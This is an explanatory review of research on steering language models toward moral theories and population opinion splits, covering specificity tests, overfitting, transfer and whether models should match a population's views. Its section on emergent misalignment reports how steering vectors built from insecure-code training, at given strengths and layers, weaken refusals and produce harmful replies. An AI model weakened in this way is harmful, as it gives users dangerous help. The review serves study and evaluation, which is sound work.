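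The competing-target test compares the vector with one built in the same way for the rival theory. Xu and Sun score every reply for both theories, and define the specificity of the Kantian vector as

Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

where Y_K(v_K) is the Kantian score of a reply steered with the Kantian vector, and Y_K(v_U) is the Kantian score of a reply steered with the utilitarian vector. They calculate the utilitarian vector's specificity in the same way and average the two. Anything that both vectors do equally to a score cancels out.

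They built the vectors from 64 situations and tested them on other situations in three models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. For each situation, they gave the model a neutral request for a decision with reasons, and the same request with a theory's name and definition added. They took the difference between the two prompts' hidden states at layer 20 and calculated a direction from these differences by three methods, including a simple average. They then added the vector at layer 20 while the model answered a neutral request.

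A larger model, Qwen3.5 27B, gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: whether it used a theory's standard, applied that standard to the situation, and supported the conclusion with it. Dividing the total by six gave a score from 0 to 1. Xu and Sun decided in advance that a specificity below 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point out of six, would be too small to be useful.

The table gives the results of the main configuration on 32 new situations, with the same measure for written instructions.

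| Model | Specificity of written definitions | Specificity of vectors | Upper bound for vectors | Pairs of identical replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.92 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

The upper bounds are one-sided, with 95 per cent confidence. Xu and Sun tested three kinds of vector at two strengths on the first eight of these situations, and all 18 combinations of vector, strength and model were below the threshold.

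In one test situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo's reply scored 0.83 for both theories. With a written instruction to reason as a Kantian, it scored 1.00 for Kantian deontology and 0 for utilitarianism. Steering with either vector left both scores at 0.83 and changed only the last two sentences of the reply.

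The last column of the table, which doesn't depend on anyone's ratings, shows that the Kantian and utilitarian vectors sometimes led to identical replies. For Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these replies differed from the unsteered one, so the two vectors had changed the text in the same way. For Qwen, most matched the unsteered reply, which suggests that the steering was too weak to have any effect.

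### What the two vectors share

The two vectors can be written as

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 is the part they share and d = (v_K − v_U)/2 is half the difference between them. If v_K were (10, 2.5) and v_U were (10, −2.5), s would be (10, 0) and d would be (0, 2.5). The difference would then account for only 6 per cent of each vector's squared length.

The real vectors have similar proportions. The cosine between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors was 0.85 to 0.90, and d accounted for 5 to 8 per cent of the squared length. The part they share points in much the same direction as the change produced by an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework. It aligns less well with the change produced by a filler paragraph as long as the definitions. The vectors for virtue ethics and two social contract theories also contain this shared part. It is not specific to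 ethics, since the vectors for an economic and a legal perspective have a similar one.

Adding s alone made replies more Kantian relative to utilitarian in all three models, although random vectors of the same length also did this to some extent. A vector built for utilitarianism could therefore make a model's reasoning relatively more Kantian at larger strengths.

Xu and Sun's vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone passed the test, with a specificity of 0.22 to 0.28, well above the threshold. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.5. When Xu and Sun added each vector at twice its natural length (the length of the average difference between hidden states), it moved replies towards its own tone.

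Stronger steering did not make the moral vectors work as intended. The larger of the two strengths in the main experiment was a sixth to a half of the vectors' natural length, depending on the model, so Xu and Sun also tested the full length and double. One model, OLMo, then exceeded the threshold, with a specificity of up to 0.14. But both of its vectors lowered the utilitarian score, with the Kantian vector lowering it more.

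### Steering along the difference

If the shared part is the problem, one remedy is to remove it and steer along d alone. At d's natural length, this separated the theories about a tenth as much as written instructions did, which was no more than a random vector did. At larger strengths, steering along d separated them between a quarter and four tenths as much as the instructions did before the replies became noticeably less coherent or less faithful to the situation.

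Xu and Sun tried to copy the effect of a written instruction directly. They took the hidden states that the instruction would have produced at the last token of the prompt and inserted them at every layer. This reproduced the probabilities of the first word of the reply, but the rest of the reply hardly differed between the two theories.

The likely reason is that a written instruction has its own tokens, which the model can draw on for every word it writes. A vector added at the end of the prompt and during the reply doesn't provide such tokens. Soft prompts and Li and Liang's layer-by-layer vectors are learned vectors placed before the question, with their own positions, so they might separate the theories better. Xu and Sun suggest Li and Liang's vectors as an example of what is needed, but they didn't test any trained vectors.

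### Two papers with a more positive conclusion

In *Where Paths Split* (2026), Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci move a model's reasoning between utilitarianism and deontology with calibrated changes to selected parts of the network. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), Shi finds a direction that separates questions framed in terms of rules from those framed in terms of consequences, and shifts models' verdicts by steering along it. Both papers attribute the effect to the moral framing, but Xu and Sun object that neither used a competing framing as a control.

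The objection that a vector may capture the shared request to apply a framework is weaker for these two papers than for vectors built against a neutral prompt. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci take the difference between frameworks so that what the frameworks share doesn't dominate, and Shi's direction also contrasts two framings. Xu and Sun's results suggest that such a direction can partly separate the theories if the steering is strong enough. They tested this kind of direction by adding it at one layer, a simpler method than the calibrated one it comes from.

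The missing control still matters, because random vectors also made replies somewhat more Kantian by lowering their utilitarian scores. A shift towards deontology could therefore come from almost any disturbance of the hidden states. How researchers measure the shift matters too. Xu and Sun say that Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci evaluate which framework a reply names, and a reply can name a theory without applying it. Xu and Sun's own results don't directly contradict Shi's, because she measures verdicts and they measure only the reasons.

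Their own test covers only two theories and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A second evaluator, Claude Opus 4.6, led to the same conclusions, but its Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first evaluator's, at 0.22 to 0.34. The weak correlation is less of a problem because the differences between written instructions were very large and the identical replies can be recognized without an evaluator.

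### What follows for matching a distribution

A vector's name matters when someone uses it to decide which vectors to combine, as VISPA does, or tells users that the model now reflects a particular value. The name may seem unimportant to someone who only wants a model's verdicts to match a target distribution, because a vector labelled "deontology" meets that goal if it moves approval from 50 to 60 per cent as the target requires.

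The test also helps show how much freedom a set of vectors provides. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 differ by a vector of length √(2 × 0.1), or 0.45. To move a hidden state by 1 along that difference, an operator must add one vector at a strength of 2.2 and subtract the other at the same strength. VISPA cannot combine vectors this way because it steers towards one value per run and averages the answers afterwards. By then, whatever the vectors share has already affected each answer.

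VISPA may be less exposed to this problem because its vectors come from texts that express or oppose a value in the same scenario, not from a request to apply a theory. But the vectors could share something else, such as a general tendency to approve. Xu and Sun cite earlier work by Xu and other colleagues on 11 models and six moral systems, in which vectors for different systems could substitute for one another, apparently through a shared representation of endorsement. VISPA worked better with selected values than with random ones, which suggests that its vectors are not fully interchangeable. A direct test would keep the six values selected for each question but replace their vectors with those of competing values, such as using the conformity vector for self-direction, and check whether the distance from people's answers grows.

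## Does the match hold outside the training questions?

A tuned model can match its target on the dilemmas used for tuning and still go wrong elsewhere. This can happen in four ways:

- The vector fits particular dilemmas. Suppose 70 per cent of people approve of the man who won't keep his former fiancée's cat, and 70 per cent approve of a woman who won't keep her former husband's dog. Tuning on the cat case lowers the model's approval there from 95 to 70 per cent but leaves it at 95 for the dog.
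- The vector fits a questionnaire's format. If most people answer 4 on a five-point scale, a vector that makes the model favour the digit 4 will match them, whatever the questions are about. The match disappears when the same questions ask for a yes or no.
- The vector fits the target's own errors. Suppose a population is evenly split, but 14 of the 20 people in a survey happen to approve. A model tuned to 70 per cent has matched its target and missed the population by 20 points.
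- The vector damages unrelated behaviour. A user asks the tuned model for a joke and gets a set-up with no punchline.

Researchers usually test the model on held-out dilemmas from the same source as the training dilemmas. These have the same format, their targets tend to contain the same kinds of error, and they don't include other kinds of request, such as asking for a joke. The test can therefore show only whether the vector has overfit to the particular dilemmas used in training. Yuan and colleagues did not report even this test.

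### Why a small vector can still overfit

Training only a few thousand parameters in a model of 8 billion can still lead to overfitting, because the risk depends on how much information the target contains, and a survey profile contains only six scores.

For a small change δ to a vector, the log-odds of "acceptable" on dilemma i change by about gᵢ·δ, where gᵢ is the gradient for that dilemma. Matching the target on n dilemmas means solving n equations,

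gᵢ·δ = cᵢ

where cᵢ is the change that dilemma i needs. With 100 dilemmas and 4,096 unknowns, there is normally a solution for any set of changes, even random ones. There are in fact infinitely many, and they can disagree about the next dilemma.

In a two-dimensional example, the training dilemma has the gradient (1, 1), and its log-odds must change by +1. The vectors (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all produce this change. On a new dilemma with the gradient (1, −1), they change the log-odds by +1, 0 and +5, respectively.

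In this simplified case, gradient descent starting from zero finds the shortest solution, (0.5, 0.5), which does not change the model's judgment on the new dilemma. This may be one reason tuned vectors often generalise better than one would expect from the number of unknowns. A ready-made steering vector is much less likely to overfit, because the researcher fits only its strength.

A single input vector can also store a long passage of text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a separate vector for each text and placed it in front of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B. The model could then reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99 per cent accuracy. For random words, which the model can't guess from context, the limit was 792 tokens.

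By their measure, a vector supplied about 4,500 bits of information about the random text. A two-way verdict takes at most one bit, so one vector might have room for about 4,500 verdicts. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, so the three pieces of "deontology" would have room for about 13,600, well short of the roughly 33,000 dilemmas that Yuan and colleagues trained on. This estimate is generous, since reciting one text is probably easier than finding the right verdict for each dilemma. The capacity was also measured on a different model. Still, a study with a few hundred dilemmas can't rule out memorisation on the grounds that its vector is too small.

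Training a small number of parameters can still change a model's behaviour substantially. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 parameters, which brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to 91 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on example answers needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance.

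### New questions and new topics

Jo provides the clearest evidence on whether a matched distribution carries over to new questions. The evidence is indirect, because he retrained the weights of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model instead of tuning embeddings, and his questions concern political opinions and a game show rather than moral dilemmas.

The opinion data contain 1,506 multiple-choice questions. Jo trained on 70 per cent of them, used 15 per cent to choose the best version of the model, and kept the remaining 15 per cent, about 226 questions, for testing. Training minimised the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities for the option letters and the shares of respondents who chose each option.

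| Version of the model | Mean Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Original, all questions | 0.22 |
| Original, one temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Retrained, held-out questions | 0.13 |
| Retrained, training questions | 0.12 |
| Original, a separate temperature for each question | 0.11 |

The two temperature methods divide the model's scores for the options by a number τ before applying the softmax function, and leave the weights unchanged. If a model splits 90/10 between two options, a τ of 2 changes the split to 75/25, because the ratio of 9 becomes its square root, 3. No temperature can change the order of the options. If people split 70/30 and the model splits 20/80, raising the temperature can only make the model approach 50/50, which is still 20 points off.

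Fitting a single temperature on the training questions achieved more than half of the improvement that retraining did. Much of the original mismatch was therefore in the model's confidence, which could be corrected without learning what people think about any particular issue. Reporting only the results before and after retraining would make all of the improvement look like learned opinions.

The retrained model beat the single temperature, but fitting a temperature to each question gave a slightly lower distance, so Jo's statement that the model beat the temperature methods is only partly right. Fitting per question uses the known answers to the question being tested, so it can't be applied to a new question. It shows roughly how much correcting confidence alone could reduce the distance. The retrained model came close to this without seeing the answers, and its similar results on training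 and held-out questions suggest that it memorised little.

The game-show questions, which were harder, come from *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people questions such as what people read besides books. Jo trained on a tenth of the 8,714 questions and tested on 80 per cent. He had the model generate 100 answers to each question, grouped answers with similar meanings, and compared the groups' probabilities with people's answers. The total variation distance fell by 0.14 on the training questions, to 0.60, but by only 0.07 on new ones, to 0.67, so about half of the improvement was specific to the training questions. Before training, the model gave none of the same answers as people on about 30 per cent of the questions. After training, this figure was 10 per cent on the training questions and 20 per cent on new ones.

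To test transfer between topics, Jo collected more opinion questions and sorted them into eight topics, including religion, gender and the environment. He trained a model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. The match improved in all but one of the combinations. Training on COVID-19 or politics helped most with questions about trust in institutions, and training on technology companies and AI helped most with questions about the culture around technology.

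Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely the topics are related. The pattern of the largest gains supports this, but a general correction of overconfidence would also produce some improvement on almost every topic. Comparing each result with that of a single temperature fitted on the same training topic would distinguish the two explanations. The answers on every topic also come from American survey respondents, so the experiment can't show whether a model tuned on one country's answers has learned anything about another's.

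### Better predictions with less disagreement

On new questions, a model's answers can move closer to the target distribution even as the simulated respondents disagree less with one another. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models on 15 questions from the World Values Survey and tested them on six others, with respondents from 12 countries. Each prompt described one respondent in about 60 words, including their religion and general values, and asked for that person's answer.

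The most accurate model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, which is built on Llama. The training carried over to the new questions by both measures, raising accuracy from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent and lowering the Wasserstein distance from 0.69 to 0.55. But the standard deviation of the model's answers fell from 64 to 50 per cent of the human figure. After training, its answers kept 70 to 87 per cent of the human spread in five Western countries, but only 11 per cent in Nigeria.

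One of the new questions was whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, whereas the Kenyans surveyed averaged 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. The model completely failed to predict how opinion is divided, even if many people will prefer its answer to the survey's.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 to add randomness did little to restore the disagreement. It changed 3.7 per cent of this model's predictions and increased its spread from 50 to 51 per cent of the human spread. Ziaei did not test temperatures above 1, though Jo allowed values up to 10.

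The choice of objective can worsen the match. In another run, Ziaei used reinforcement learning to reward a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for each answer in proportion to the share of people who gave it. This rewards giving the majority's answer more than matching the distribution. If people split 60/40, a model that always gives the majority's answer receives an average reward of 0.60, while one that matches the split receives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. The model's spread fell from 73 to 21 per cent of the human figure. Cross-entropy with the full split of answers does not have this flaw.

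### Learning the questionnaire instead of the values

Training on surveys can also teach a model to answer survey questions without learning the values behind the answers. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate adapter (a set of add-on matrices) on World Values Survey answers from each of ten cultures. They then had the models judge whether texts from each culture were offensive. If the Korean adapter had learned something about Korean values, it should judge Korean texts more accurately than the other nine adapters do.

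A culture's own adapter often wasn't the best one for that culture. For each culture, the researchers divided the F1 score of its own adapter by that of the best adapter, then averaged the results. The average would be 1 if every adapter were the best on its own culture. For the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.76.

After training, the share of unusable replies from this model fell from 21.2 to 10.8 per cent, but its average F1 also fell, from 30.0 to 28.0. The version without instruction training also gave fewer unusable replies, and its F1 rose from 23.8 to 27.2. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that training on the survey had improved the models' ability to follow instructions, but not necessarily their grasp of cultural values. Masoud and colleagues' check on a second survey is open to the same doubt.

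Adding short scenarios about social norms to the survey data raised the instruction-trained Llama's score from 0.76 to 0.89. But a high score is harder to interpret than a low one, because if all ten adapters behaved identically, each would tie for best on its own culture and the score would be 1.

A more direct test for format-fitting keeps a question's layout and removes its content. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) applies this test to models trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Critics had suggested that such models exploit patterns in past choices without using what the participants saw. The researchers replaced the details of each trial with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", and cut the instructions to a minimum. They then measured what fraction of a model's advantage over guessing remained, from 1 (all) to 0 (none).

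The models scored 0.84 on average over 27 experiments when only the instructions were removed. With the content masked, they scored −0.12, slightly worse than guessing, so they did depend on the content. One could run the same test on a moral questionnaire by changing every item to "How acceptable is it to do something to someone?" and keeping the answer scale. If a tuned vector still moved the model's answers to the population's most common ratings, the vector would have captured how people use the scale.

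### From survey answers to advice and action

A vector could pass all these tests and still change only the model's answers to questionnaires. Yu and colleagues showed that steering can carry over from one questionnaire to another, but people mostly use models for advice, writing and other tasks.

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to give a low rating to one value at a time. On held-out descriptions of that value, the ratings fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on a six-point scale, while ratings of other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The researchers then gave the models personal conflicts from Reddit. GPT-4o had labelled each conflict with the main value at stake and the verdict expected from someone who cared less about that value.

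On average, the verdicts moved slightly in the expected direction. The shift was equivalent to moving about 9 percentage points of probability from one verdict to its opposite for Qwen3 8B, 5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3 for Falcon3 7B. Steering vectors built from the same survey statements had almost no effect.

Conformity did not carry over. Its survey ratings fell, but the verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. The researchers noticed that most descriptions of conformity were about restraint, such as following protocols, while descriptions of other values were more often about doing something. When they rewrote the conformity items as active goals, the shifts became positive in all three models, though still small. When they rewrote the items for universalism (concern for all people and for nature) in terms of restraint, Qwen's shift on that value reversed. A match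 on a questionnaire may therefore depend on wording that no respondent would consider important.

The researchers also had the models play text adventures with a fixed set of actions at each step. Models trained to give less weight to achievement scored fewer points. Training them to give less weight to power had mixed effects.

People's survey answers also predict their choices only weakly. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a values questionnaire and a set of situations from Reddit posts asking for advice. For each situation, the models and people chose one of four actions, each expressing a different value. Across the ten values in the questionnaire, the correlation between how highly a value was rated and how often the chosen actions expressed it was about 0.3 for models and 0.4 for people. With only ten values, these estimates are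 too imprecise to show whether models and people differ.

If people's questionnaire answers predict their choices poorly, a model that always acted on its survey profile would behave differently from the population it is supposed to match. Matching the advice people give requires tuning the vector with that advice as the target.

The models also chose almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between their value profiles, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The average model and the average person still agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.99.

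Neither study had the models write free-form advice. The closest experiment with tuned vectors is Masoud and colleagues' comparison of longer replies, in which language models judged the replies. Nobody appears to have tuned a vector on moral survey answers and then compared the model's free-form advice with advice from the same population.

### Damage to unrelated abilities

Jo's two models got worse in different ways. The model trained on opinions gave fewer correct answers in almost every one of 15 randomly chosen subjects from the MMLU knowledge test, and it was less certain of its choices. Jo suggests that training on option letters had disrupted how the model uses them elsewhere. Learning to divide probability between options would be expected to make a model somewhat less certain, but that alone would not change which option it ranks first.

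He also asked the model eight open questions, on topics from the capital of France to the death penalty, 100 times each. The replies looked no different from the original model's.

Training on game-show answers had the opposite effect. The model's MMLU score and confidence rose, but about one in three of its stories stopped before the end. Its jokes consistently stopped after the set-up, for example after the question of why the scarecrow had won an award. It had learned from the training data to give answers a few words long. A researcher who checked only MMLU would have concluded that training had damaged the opinion model and improved the game-show model.

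The cultural adapters also changed scores on general knowledge. For the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the average MMLU score fell from 45.4 before survey training to 42.8 after it. Adilazuarda and colleagues call this an improvement, but their table shows a decline. For the version without instruction training, the average fell only from 35.1 to 33.6, but the Bengali adapter scored 48.7 and the Turkish one 19.7. A small change in the average over ten adapters can therefore hide serious damage from some of them.

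All these experiments changed the models' weights. With a learned word or a soft prompt, an operator can limit the damage by using the vector only for moral questions, but not if the vector stays active in every conversation.

### When steering makes a model harmful

The most serious side effect would be a loss of safety. Earlier research showed that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can have the same effect without changing the model's weights.

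They trained a copy of each model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, ran the original and the copy on the same programming requests, and averaged the difference between their hidden states. They then multiplied this average vector by three and added it to two to four middle layers of the original model while it read a prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its reply.

The test used 613 harmful requests from two existing collections, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, on subjects such as fraud, malware and disinformation. GPT-4o mini rated each reply for harmfulness and coherence. Cao and colleagues counted a reply only if it was both harmful and reasonably coherent. To count as harmful, a reply to a HEx-PHI request needed the highest harm rating, while a reply to a StrongREJECT request needed only a rating above zero.

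The table gives the percentage of such replies on StrongREJECT and then on HEx-PHI.

| Model | Original | Copy trained on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 19.8 / 28.7 | 23.3 / 35.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 / 0.0 | 13.4 / 26.3 | 19.8 / 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 / 0.3 | 11.5 / 21.7 | 18.2 / 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 1.6 / 4.3 | 21.7 / 32.7 | 57.5 / 62.0 |
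| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 / 2.7 | 1.9 / 6.7 | 11.2 / 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 / 4.3 | 0.6 / 8.0 | 20.4 / 34.0 |

In every case, the steered model gave more harmful replies than the copy the vector came from. A vector made in the same way from secure code produced no harmful replies in Qwen3.5 27B, so steering alone did not cause the harm.

The rate on StrongREJECT depended heavily on the vector's strength. In a separate series on Qwen3.5 27B, with the vector added to the first 16 layers, the rate was 0.3 per cent at a strength of 1, 37.4 per cent at 2.5 and zero at 5. Only 4 of the 313 replies at a strength of 5 were coherent, so counting harmful replies without checking coherence might make a broken model look safe.

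These vectors came from deliberately bad training data, and Cao and colleagues did not test vectors for moral values. They cite earlier studies that are closer to the case of a well-meant vector. In those studies, random vectors weakened models' refusals, and vectors for harmless purposes, such as producing a particular output format, made models easier to trick into harmful answers. Cao and colleagues' results are also narrower than their title suggests, because every request was harmful and so the results mainly show that the vectors weakened refusal. Emergent misalignment originally referred to harmful answers to ordinary open questions, and a model can show it while still refusing harmful requests.

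The exact percentages are uncertain because each configuration ran with one random seed. For Qwen3.5 27B on StrongREJECT, the paper gives a rate of 23.3 per cent in its main results and 33.6 per cent in its comparison of layers, although both appear to use the same layers and strength.

### A test that could tell the failures apart

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 dilemmas on ten topics, such as family, money and work, and 100 people have judged each dilemma. The following design would show which kinds of failure a tuned vector has.

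1. **Divide the judges as well as the dilemmas.** Use 50 people's judgments of each dilemma as the target and compare the tuned model with the other 50. A vector that fits the accidents of one sample will do worse on the other. With 50 judges, even a perfect model would miss an evenly split dilemma by about 6 points on average. If the target is a consensus of models, the comparison should still be with people.
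2. **Hold out whole topics.** Tune on nine topics, test on the tenth, and repeat until each topic has been the test. The prompts must not contain information from the test answers. Ziaei's descriptions of respondents, for example, used value indices calculated partly from two of the six test questions, though leaving those two out did not change the main result.
3. **Test on another questionnaire and on free text.** The second questionnaire should use a different answer scale. For free text, ask for advice on the held-out dilemmas, and have people who don't know which model wrote it record the verdict it implies. Other people should write advice on the same dilemmas for comparison.
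4. **Reword every test item.** Tell the story in the third person, reverse the question, and replace "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. Include a version with the content masked, where a vector that has learned about morality should lose its advantage.
5. **Compare with simpler methods.** These should include a plain written prompt describing the population, a single temperature fitted on the training dilemmas, and untrained vectors inserted in the same place. A further run should train on shuffled targets, to show how much of the match on the training dilemmas is memorisation.
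6. **Measure unrelated behaviour with the vector active.** Use a knowledge test and a set of harmful requests, and score coherence separately. Someone should also read a sample of stories, jokes and ordinary conversation from beginning to end.
7. **Repeat everything with at least five random seeds.** Ten topics and five seeds make 50 runs. At the four hours that one pass took Yuan and colleagues, with a far larger set of dilemmas, this would need at most about 200 hours on one data-centre GPU for each pass through the data.

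The main result should be the average gap per dilemma between the model and the second group of judges on the held-out topics, along with the spread of the model's answers. The researcher should decide in advance how large an improvement over the written prompt would count. If the prompt misses by 15 points and the tuned vector by 12, but the vector's result varies between 9 and 16 across seeds, a single run could have shown either method to be better.

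## Should a model's moral answers match a population's?

Matching a population's split of opinion is a reasonable aim when a model simulates that population for research, but less so when it advises individuals. The model can still improve its moral advice by reporting the measured split in its reply.

### The case for matching

People who favour matching start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. Sorensen and colleagues point out that many modern societies treat accepting competing values as a value in itself, and that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. Russo and colleagues add that people probably depend on advice most when opinion is divided, since hardly anyone needs help to see that taking sweets from a toddler is wrong.

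Giving millions of users the same answer hides this disagreement. Dickerson and colleagues argue that when a model keeps choosing the same kidney patient, its choice looks authoritative, even though people find other choices morally plausible too. This apparent authority makes the decision harder to contest.

A developer's training can already move a model's answers away from a population's, so leaving the model unchanged is not neutral. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after the training that makes them helpful assistants. On international survey questions, the Jensen–Shannon distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B.

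The last argument is about accountability. A developer has to choose some reference for a model's values, and outsiders can check a measured population but not a developer's taste. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues note that the researchers who first trained a model on a written "constitution" admitted to choosing its principles in a fairly ad hoc way. Conitzer and colleagues expect input from a broad group to make a system fairer, less likely to miss something important and more widely accepted.

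These arguments support consulting a population and making its disagreement visible, but they don't show that a model should pick its answers at random from the population's answers. Jo also writes that other forms of pluralism may be equally valuable in other settings.

### What people believe and what is right

The oldest objection is that a common belief can be wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) raise it against Delphi, a model trained on crowd workers' moral judgments, in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They cite a contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight was very close. That worked because the ox had a weight that someone could check, whereas a moral question has no such answer. Their example of a mistaken majority is prejudice against Roma people, which most people hold in some parts of Europe. A model trained on those people's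 judgments could learn the same prejudice.

Moral views also change through argument, as they did over slavery. Talat and colleagues describe a moral model built from existing judgments as "populism without democracy", because it relies on majority opinion but gives people no way to take part or argue back.

Delphi's developers reply in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) that their aims are primarily descriptive, with some correction for social bias. But a system that answers a user's question with "It's wrong" is telling the user what to think, whatever its developers intended. The reply is more convincing when a sociologist uses a tuned model to estimate that 70 per cent of a population would approve of an act, because that is a claim about the population's opinions and not about whether the act is right. Talat and colleagues allow for this use if researchers justify it by comparison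 with surveys, experiments and other established methods.

A better defence treats people's judgments as evidence. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish the rule a system uses to combine judgments from the standard for whether an outcome is right. If most users say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, that is evidence of what they would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the model should reproduce them. The developer might reasonably give copyright holders a veto.

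An operator can also exclude some answers before matching the rest. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to a window of reasonable answers, and *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) acknowledges that the leading pluralist proposals already accept the need for constraints. If a population splits 50/30/20 over three answers and the operator rules out the third, the target becomes 62.5/37.5 over the other two. The model no longer repeats the excluded opinion, but the target again depends partly on the operator's own judgment, because the operator decides which answers are reasonable.

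Matching does have one advantage over giving the majority's answer. In a society where 10 per cent of people opposed slavery, a model that followed the majority would have told every user that slavery was acceptable. A matched model would have told one user in ten that it was wrong, but would still have told the other nine that it was acceptable.

### One dilemma and 1,000 users

Suppose 70 per cent of a population think the man may refuse to keep his former fiancée's cat, and 1,000 members of that population, split 700 to 300 in the same way, ask a model about the case. Suppose also that one in ten people who hear a verdict opposed to their own adopts it. That rate is invented, but it lets us compare three policies.

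| | Sample an answer | Give the majority answer | Describe the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users hear | 700 "acceptable", 300 "unacceptable" | 1,000 "acceptable" | 1,000 hear that opinion is 70/30, with reasons |
| Gap from the population | 0 | 30 points | No verdict to compare |
| Chance that two users hear opposite verdicts | 42% | 0 | 0 |
| Users who change their minds | 21 in each direction | 30, all to "acceptable" | Unknown |

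Sampling has an advantage in the last row. Of the 700 who approve, 210 hear "unacceptable" and 21 of them switch. Of the 300 who disapprove, 210 hear "acceptable" and 21 of them switch, so the population stays at 70/30. If the model always gives the majority answer, the minority shrinks every time people consult it, and after ten rounds only about 105 of the original 300 still disapprove.

But the 42 people who changed their minds under sampling did so because of a random draw. A user who is told "unacceptable" can't tell that most people disagree, or that the next user got the opposite answer. Anyone who wants approval can keep asking, and has a 97 per cent chance of getting it within three attempts.

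Sampling is hard to defend as advice whether or not the dilemma has a right answer. If it does, and the majority is right in 80 per cent of such dilemmas, a model that always gives the majority answer is right 80 per cent of the time. A model that samples, giving the majority answer 70 per cent of the time, is right only 62 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If there is no right answer, the model delivers either verdict with more confidence than it deserves.

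The majority answer is not always well defined either. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be keeping the cat (A), finding it a new home (B) and sending it to the woman's family (C). Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

- The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
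- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and transfers its votes. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the method drops the narrowest of these results, A over B, and B wins.

A model that samples or describes people's first choices does not need a rule for choosing between them. Its answers would show that 35 per cent prefer A, 39 per cent B and 26 per cent C.

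### Telling the user about the split

A reply that describes the split could state that about 70 per cent of a named group found the man's refusal acceptable, give the main reasons on each side and leave the decision to the user. This fits the ideal assistant that Tan and colleagues propose, which recognises that some choices are hard, doesn't pretend to know which option is better and helps the person make an informed choice.

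Listing both sides without saying how many people hold each view can make a 95/5 split look like an even debate. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do so. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using voting rules to select several answers and having the model list them as typical ones. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several defensible views, whereas an earlier system needed a group of models and another model to summarise their answers.

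Nobody has surveyed a population on most of the dilemmas that users bring, so a model with tuned embeddings could be useful for estimating how opinion splits. The operator could report the model's probability of "acceptable" in the reply as that estimate, instead of drawing a verdict from it. The reply should also give a margin of error. Even a direct survey of 32 people that finds 70 per cent approval has a margin of about 16 percentage points, and the model adds its own error to that.

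Describing the split will still influence some users, who will simply side with the 70 per cent. An experiment would be needed to show whether it sways people less than a verdict does. Some users may also not want a description of the split. In the test by Russo and colleagues, people found replies that merged several perspectives more pluralistic but showed little preference for them.

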